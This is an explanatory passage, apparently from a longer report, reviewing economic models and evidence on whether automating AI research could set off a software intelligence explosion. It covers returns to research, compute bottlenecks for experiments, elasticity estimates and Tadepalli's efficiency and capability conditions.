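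AI could also learn more efficiently than the brain. By the standards of language models, a brain of its size should learn from thousands of years of data, far more than a lifetime provides. Human experts also spend only a small part of their lives studying their own subject, often from poor material. Brain cells send signals slowly and adjust their connections using only local information, whereas a training algorithm can adjust a whole network at once. Davidson and Houlden guess at the gain from each difference and multiply the guesses, which gives a range from 10,000-fold to a hundred-trillion-fold. They cut the top to ten-billion-fold because some gains may overlap.

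No one has seen software improve this much. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude. The low end of the range is twice as many orders of magnitude, and the high end is more than five times as many. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge a "fair amount of guesswork" in this parameter and say it is the one most in need of caution.

If r starts near 1, progress accelerates only mildly, even if the limits on it are generous. If r starts at 1.2 with 11 orders of magnitude of improvement still possible, it drops below 1 once training efficiency has risen about 70-fold. Until then, each doubling takes at most 3% less time than the one before, because Davidson and Houlden also assume strong crowding. They estimate that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%. In this middle case, nearly all the extra speed comes from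 the initial eightfold jump.

### The results, and what moves them

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and an 18% chance that more than ten would. They round these to 60% and 20%. They put the chance of three years of progress in four months at 41%, and of ten years of progress in four months at 12%.

If everything after automation happened three times more slowly, a run that now takes four months would take a year. The four-month figures would then apply to a full year, so the chance of three years of progress in one year would be 41% instead of 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress would be 12% instead of 18%. Such rapid progress would be less likely but far from impossible. With a hundredfold slowdown, the only runs that would still make three years of progress in one year are those that originally did so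 in less than four days.

The three-year result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so it has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. If software improved at a constant pace after automation, there would be a 60% chance of reaching three years, because that is the chance that the initial speed-up is more than sixfold. Reaching ten years would take a speed-up of more than 20-fold, which has a 17% chance.

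These figures almost match the simulation, but partly by luck, since some runs speed up after automation and others slow down. The match is much worse for shorter bursts. A constant pace gives only a 21% chance of three years of progress in four months, about half the simulated figure, and no chance of ten years in four months, which requires acceleration and therefore an r well above 1.

One variant supports the same conclusion. In it, AI takes over research gradually during five years of growth in compute, so Davidson and Houlden start earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and three more orders of magnitude to go. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, rising to 59%, but the chance of ten years in one almost doubles, to 32%. In another variant, companies must retrain their models from scratch, and training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. This changes the results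 by only a percentage point or two.

Researchers disagree about whether this consistency is reassuring. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in its exact numbers, but they do think the broad picture is meaningful. In that picture, progress could easily be three times as fast for a year and might be ten times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. However, all the variants use the same history of computer vision and the same guesses about limits, so their agreement is little evidence that those inputs are right.

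Other forecasters come to very different conclusions. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff, forecasts an explosion so fast that only about a fifth of the simulation's runs are faster. A percentage such as 57% follows from the assumed ranges and doesn't measure how likely those ranges are to be correct.

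### The case for sharply diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has a heavy burden of proof. They need to show that growth would stay extremely fast while machine intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and a recent trend isn't enough to show that. For example, world population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. But in 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

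Thorstad expects new ideas to become harder to find in AI research, as they have in other fields. The main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold increase in the research required to sustain it.

Falling output per researcher, as in this example, is compatible with an explosion as long as it falls more slowly than the workforce grows. With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson cite a similar estimate for the chips used in AI and a higher one, about 7, for computing hardware in general, though they warn that both may be too high. If every doubling in chip performance had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated throughout the period, even as each researcher achieved less and less.

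Thorstad has a better argument from the end of Moore's law, which many forecasters expect this decade and most of the others think has already happened. High returns lasted for decades and then ran into physical limits. Returns to AI software research could also hit limits, perhaps much earlier than Davidson and Houlden assume. Eth and Davidson reply that there is no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AI that can automate research. Humans are probably just the first animals clever enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the cleverest thing possible. This makes some further improvement plausible, but it doesn't establish whether r would stay above 1 during that improvement.

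How much this matters depends on the forecast. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will become as far superior to us as we are to mice, or at least several orders of magnitude more intelligent, and sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. Compressing three years of AI progress into one requires far less, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation can produce that speedup even when r starts below 1.

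A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a much weaker feedback loop. Computer chess ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like playing chess, a machine's speed of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After T years, its intelligence would grow roughly like T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. It would rise only about 20-fold between year 10 and year 100. The post presents such diminishing returns in machine design as very plausible but not certain.

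Thorstad makes a similar point about hardware. According to an online summary of the paper, Thorstad cites a study by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential hardware improvements produced only linear performance gains.

Ord replies that the line is straight because chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, which is odds of 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and it isn't clear which scale is right for intelligence.

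The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much more research the same chips can do. Erdil and colleagues convert chess ratings into computing requirements, with a gain of 100 points equal to a doubling of efficiency. On that scale, Stockfish has improved exponentially, by 55% a year. This reply is weaker if research progress depends on having one brilliant designer instead of many good ones, because ratings are then what count.

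Chess still isn't an example of an explosion, because with r at 0.83, if Stockfish did all its own research, each doubling of its efficiency would take longer than the last. But Erdil and colleagues' estimates of λ and β imply that its efficiency would eventually grow as roughly the twelfth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but far faster than T × log T.

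## Whether scarce compute for experiments stops the acceleration

A company with unlimited AI labour and a fixed stock of chips could still progress slowly, because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and about 90% for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI research depends this heavily on experiments, returns to research (r) above 1 may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Acceleration would also depend on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

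### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher. If it is 0.5, the company will use only 0.5% more, because compute is a poor replacement for researchers.

Economists usually combine the two inputs like this:

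F = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is research output, E is compute for experiments, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. The weight w is compute's initial share of research spending. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^w × L^(1 − w).

The table sets E, L and F to 1 at the start and gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour and twice the compute |
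|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 45 |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | 273 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double research output, and once labour has grown a thousandfold, only more compute helps. If the elasticity is 2, more labour keeps raising output, and doubling compute after the same thousandfold increase adds less than 3%.

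In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for the feedback loop. They use F as the research input in the idea production function and hold everything fixed except the algorithms and the AI labour that grows with them.

If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour eventually does nearly all the work, and an explosion still requires r to be above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, doubling AI labour less than doubles research output, so r × (1 − w) must be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research output hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

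In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. Even with an elasticity of 1, r would then have to be above 3, and none of their central estimates is that high. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for the lack of new compute for experiments, lowering r by a quarter in their simulation.

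### Estimates from company spending

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. For each company they estimated staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as compute got cheaper relative to wages. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the slope of that relationship is the elasticity.

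Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make them good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run (research compute divided by training compute). This gave an estimate of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

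The two versions disagree because a unit of compute got much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is getting cheaper, this suggests that companies are using it to replace labour, but if it is getting more expensive, it suggests that they can't do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for research compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence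 for it.

The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but the estimate went from above the threshold to about one standard error below it.

In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI labour in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

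### Can AI researchers get round the bottleneck?

Because there is so little direct evidence, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing and argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reconstructs the argument by calculating how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's chips. The middle column below gives Davidson's figures, which assume equal weights for labour and compute. The last column is a new calculation using Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute is two thirds of spending.

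| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, compute weighted two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and doubts that it is even below 30. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. Davidson therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. However, if compute has a weight of two thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a maximum of only 7.6.

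AI researchers are more open to a low maximum. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, and the overall speed-up to be between twofold and 20-fold.

A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports the upper end of that range. It imagines three companies with the same total compute. The first has 500 million H100 chips for about a week, the second has 10 million for a year, and the third has 200,000 for 50 years. The third also has 50 times as many staff as the second, all of them world-class. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so that a year feels like 50 and the chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their speed. The second company should make far more progress than the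 first, whose staff hardly have time to think. If moving from the second company to the third helps as much, which sceptics dispute, the third should progress at least ten times as fast as the second, and the post's best guess is 20 times.

Davidson also argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods, because companies have time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might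 reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

A different reply is that the number of experiments wouldn't stay fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Compute for experiments and AI labour would then both become more productive as software improved, and if they did so at the same rate, there would be no ceiling at any elasticity. Returns would still be lower than if research needed no experiments. Past improvements in algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so historical estimates of r already include some of the benefit.

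The reply also fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Efficiency gains improve the largest training runs as much as the experiments, so a company that wants its experiments to keep up with its best models can't run more of them. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's compute could support has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck. But Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. The growth of training runs may therefore have kept measured progress up while new discoveries slowed, and it couldn't do that if compute stopped growing.

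Davidson points out that AI companies have several ways to improve their systems, and only one of them has to work without large experiments. Companies could build better tools around finished models or use AI to generate training data. Cunningham and colleagues explain why such gains might produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and any further gain has to come from the other. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast.

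Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, taking compute bottlenecks into account. Growth counts as an explosion only if effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### How much compute better judgment saves

Much of this disagreement is about how much more progress good judgment can get from limited compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent did all the coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

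The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could typically match the best expert attempt on each task in less than half the computing time. It used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This compute efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend continued and also held for research at the leading companies, after a year the same chips would do the work of 16 times as many, which would more than make up for a halt in the growth of compute.

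There are good reasons to doubt that the trend will carry over. The models' final scores, measured against the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with less compute, but they are improving much more slowly at surpassing it. Each task also fits on one chip and comes with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

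Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and none had a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may be part of the reason.

One test comes close to measuring how well thinking replaces experiments. In it, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, while the total cost of a run rose 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

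An AI that could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have gone about half the way from the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score to that limit. On the current trend, models won't get 90% of the way until October 2030.

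Good judgment also includes choosing problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The AI proposals matched the broad directions of the human work but were far behind on concrete approaches and expected success.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into two existing forecasts, though they call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improving research judgment is enough for runaway progress rises from 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a fully automated laboratory could sustain its own acceleration under most plausible assumptions. But a laboratory that still spent a third of its research budget on human researchers could not, once experiments took more than about 30% of the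 budget. Experiments already take about 60% if compute is two thirds of research spending and 90% of that compute goes to experiments.

That share may be falling. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Suppose the elasticity is 0.83 with equal weights, so that unlimited AI labour can make research at most 32 times as fast. As in the earlier example, let r be 1.2 and λ be 1, and suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. If unlimited AI labour arrives all at once and compute stays fixed, software becomes 64 times as efficient in just over a year, a gain that would have taken nearly four years at the old pace. By then discoveries are so much harder that progress has fallen back to its old pace, and it keeps slowing.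 After ten years, software is about 900 times as efficient as at the start, whereas tripling every year would have made it 59,000 times as efficient.

A compute bottleneck can therefore allow a short burst of very fast progress and still prevent a lasting acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress starts at only twice its old pace and falls back to the old pace in under seven months.

If compute keeps growing, software's log growth rate eventually settles at r times that of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached this rule by leaving labour out of their model. Unlimited AI labour makes software more efficient at any given date, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. The table applies the rule with r at 1.2, starting from 2.5-fold annual growth in compute.

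| Log growth rate of compute | Yearly growth in compute | Long-run yearly growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| A half | 58% | 73% |
| A tenth | 10% | 12% |
| A hundredth | 0.9% | 1.1% |

More AI labour can't make up for any of these losses, because labour is no longer the scarce input. An elasticity of exactly 1 avoids the problem only if returns are high enough for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1.2 and compute weighted two thirds, software's log growth rate settles at twice that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate still halves software's. At the same r, software can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if the elasticity is above 1, or if the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labour.

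If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the number they can run depends on the size of training runs as well as the supply of chips. A company that gets ten times as much compute and makes its training runs ten times as large can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before. When chips are scarce, it could instead keep its training runs the same size and use every new chip for experiments. Its algorithms would improve faster, but its models would no longer benefit from larger training runs.

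## Efficiency and capability: two conditions that must both hold

Most of the models so far begin once AI can do all of AI research. Until then, people still do part of it, and their part can slow the rest. In Tadepalli's model, software progress can keep accelerating during this period with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, but only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks (capability), and it has to get more done on those tasks with each unit of compute (efficiency). By the central estimates, capability is improving more than three times as fast as necessary, but efficiency progress would only have to slow by about 7% to prevent an explosion.

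### Why neither is enough alone

The idea production function adds up research effort as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do only a share α. Every task is necessary, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 in the central case.

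Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, counted in equivalent human researchers. When AI labour is plentiful, people leave AI every task it can do and concentrate on the others. Total research effort is then

S = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When AI labour is scarcer, people also take on some of the tasks that AI can do, and S is L + X. The table shows new calculations of what these formulas imply if human researchers would produce 1 unit of effort without AI.

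| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 959 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it more efficient soon stops helping. Raising AI labour from 10 times human labour to an unlimited amount increases total research effort only from 4.3 to 5.9 times what people would achieve alone, because a fixed number of people still have to do the other half. Research effort can't exceed L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much AI labour there is, where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

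Capability gains alone fail to sustain an intelligence explosion for a different reason. If the chips can supply only as much labour as the human staff, total effort is twice that of the staff alone, whether AI can do half the tasks or nearly all of them, because doing more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without them, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed workforce makes slower progress as discoveries get harder.

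### The two returns

The level of AI technology, A, follows the idea production function, with λ for crowding and β for fishing out. Each 1% improvement in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. That share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Tadepalli then defines efficiency returns and capability returns as

r_E = λη ÷ β

r_C = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

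Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research effort doubles when cumulative effort doubles. The factor 1 − σ appears because the ceiling rises faster than the human share falls. If σ is 0.61, halving the human share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as AI labour or the ceiling, whichever grows more slowly. Both r_E and r_C must therefore exceed 1.

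Progress accelerates more strongly the further the smaller return exceeds 1. If that return is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research (after allowing for duplicated work) makes technology grow about 5% faster. If it is 0.99, each doubling makes technology grow less than 1% slower. These are opposite outcomes in the model, but nobody could tell them apart for a long time.

### From time horizons to research tasks

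Both returns, like r, come from log growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing 2.5-fold a year, a log growth rate of 0.92, and research effort 2.4-fold a year, a rate of 0.86. The research effort estimate is based on staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r_E of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none that take longer, so a longer horizon automates whatever work lies in between. How much work that is depends on how researchers' hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli assumes that, above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). Capability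 returns are then

r_C = (k × s × growth rate of the time horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, using task lengths from METR's human testers. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a log growth rate of 1.93 a year. Software accounts for a share s of that growth, 46%. The rest comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute were fixed. Software progress alone therefore shrinks the share of work left to humans by about 69% a year, and r_C is 3.45.

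The estimate of k is based on just 15 tasks. None of the measured tasks is longer than 18.5 hours, and Tadepalli had to exclude most of METR's longest ones because no tester had completed them. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work and r_C falls to about 1.4.

Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that AI with today's 27-hour time horizon can already do about 94% of the work in AI research. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that no model met the standard it sets for employees. The formula for r_C uses only the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks, so r_C could still be right even if the curve gets the current share wrong. But the mismatch suggests that a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, averaging only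 3.2 on its 16-point "messiness" scale.

### An explosion in half the simulations

To account for the uncertainty in these inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
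| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The model produces a software intelligence explosion in the 49% of draws where both returns exceed 1. Only the capability return exceeds 1 in 37% of draws, only the efficiency return does in 7%, and neither does in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency returns are smaller than capability returns in 80% of draws, and this comparison doesn't depend on whether either one exceeds 1.

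The median for capability is well below the central estimate of 3.45 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. The central estimate therefore makes the capability condition look more likely to hold than the simulation does.

### How much each could slow

The next table shows how much progress could slow before each return fell to 1, if research effort kept growing 2.4-fold a year. The slowdowns are new calculations from Tadepalli's estimates, though Tadepalli also gives a figure of about 6% for efficiency.

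| | Present rate | Rate at the threshold | Tolerable cut in the log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, central estimate | 2.5-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 7% |
| Capability, central estimate | time horizon doubles every 4.3 months | every 15 months | 71% |
| Capability, median of draws | time horizon doubles every 4.3 months | every 8.7 months | 50% |

The width of the intervals matters more than these figures. At the top of its 95% interval, efficiency progress could slow by 60% and still meet its condition, but at the bottom it would have to be more than twice as fast as it is now. Capability progress could slow by 88% at the top of its interval, but would have to be two thirds faster at the bottom.

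A 7% slowdown wouldn't change the odds much, reducing the share of draws in which efficiency returns exceed 1 from 56% to about 50%. Halving efficiency progress would reduce that share to about 8%, making an explosion rare. Halving capability progress would reduce the share of draws that meet the capability condition from 85% to about 50%.

As with r, these limits apply only if companies keep expanding their research effort at the same rate. If growth in research effort and AI progress slowed by the same proportion, neither return would change.

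Tadepalli concludes that limiting efficiency is more promising than limiting capability for a government that wants to prevent a software explosion. In the model, a cap on efficiency would work however fast capability improved. Limits on capability would make no difference until capability became the bottleneck.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

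Tadepalli averages four estimates whose log growth rates differ more than tenfold. Half the weight goes to *The Price of Progress*, the only one that measures the cost of running models. The other three concern training. One covers language models from 2012 to 2023, another covers computer vision, and the lowest counts only the gains Gundlach and colleagues found that don't depend on training scale.

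Other researchers estimate much faster progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's figure that prices fall 13-fold a year comes from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

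The last column below is a new calculation, which divides each log growth rate by Tadepalli's 0.86 for research effort.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly gain | Implied r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | training, scale-independent gains only | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Computer vision | training | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | training | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | running, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
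| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | training, including later stages | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Roodman | running, full fall in price | 13-fold | 3.0 |
| MIRI | training, including later stages | 16- to 60-fold | 3.2 to 4.8 |

Not all of the high figures belong in the formula. Roodman's includes cheaper chips, which a company with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get, and any cuts in profit margins. *The Price of Progress* tries to remove both. It uses models with public weights, which anyone can run, so competition keeps the markup small. It then divides by the fall in hardware prices. Together, these adjustments reduce a total price fall of five- to tenfold a year to about threefold. The estimate Tadepalli uses has a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. That range alone would put r_E anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2.

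Gains in training efficiency may also overstate how much cheaper AI becomes to run. Under the rule in MacAskill and Moorhouse's preprint, a tenfold improvement in training efficiency cuts running costs only about 3.2-fold. Ho's best guess would then give an r_E of 1.3 instead of 2.7.

Ho doesn't have much confidence in the training estimates. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because researchers often don't know how much compute a model used and benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Ho notes that one of his earlier estimates was based on the wrong assumption that every company had equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower.

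He also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but somebody first has to train the larger model. With a fixed stock of chips, companies might run short of better large models to distill.

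If scale-independent gains were the only ones that continued after compute stopped growing, r_E would be about 0.1 and an explosion would have no realistic chance. That assumption is probably too pessimistic. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli's figure comes from the leading companies, whose staff more than doubled each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, which would raise r_E to 4.4. A broader measure that includes compute for experiments grows about 3.2-fold a year and would lower r_E to 0.8. Staff counts also leave out ideas that companies take from universities and other fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises this problem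 about measures of research input in general. Finally, Tadepalli divides efficiency gains that go back as far as 2012 by staff growth that starts in late 2022, so the periods don't match.

### What the model leaves out

In Tadepalli's model, compute is needed only to run AI researchers, not for experiments or for training new models. Tadepalli describes the omission of experiments as critical. In a review covered by Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions. If that remains true, progress could stall even with both returns above 1.

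AI researchers could also become hard to organise. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work and combine the results. In Tadepalli's equation, crowding makes extra researchers less useful, but always to the same degree, so adding more never becomes pointless.

The other elasticities are also constant, so each improvement in technology removes the same fraction of the remaining human tasks, and efficiency never approaches a limit. If instead AI could never do 5% of the tasks, progress would eventually slow, but there could still be a very large burst first, because research effort could rise to at most about 2,200 times what humans could produce alone.

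In the model, a newly automated task also takes no more compute than one automated earlier. But *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best AI models has been rising three- to 18-fold a year, as they get bigger and reason for longer. When AI first becomes able to do a task, running many copies of it may be too expensive. The delay might be short, because the price of a given level of performance falls fastest at the highest levels. On a PhD-level science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

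Other simplifications make an explosion look harder than it might be. Tadepalli counts AI that outperforms the best humans at a task only as more efficient at it, so the model doesn't separately account for exceptional judgment about which research to pursue. The model also assumes that AI never takes over research completely. If AI did, people would no longer slow research down and the capability condition would no longer apply, but r_E would still have to exceed 1.

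### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the production of goods as well as ideas. They set σ at 0.3, which makes missing tasks even harder to replace. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so if machines did all the work software now does, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

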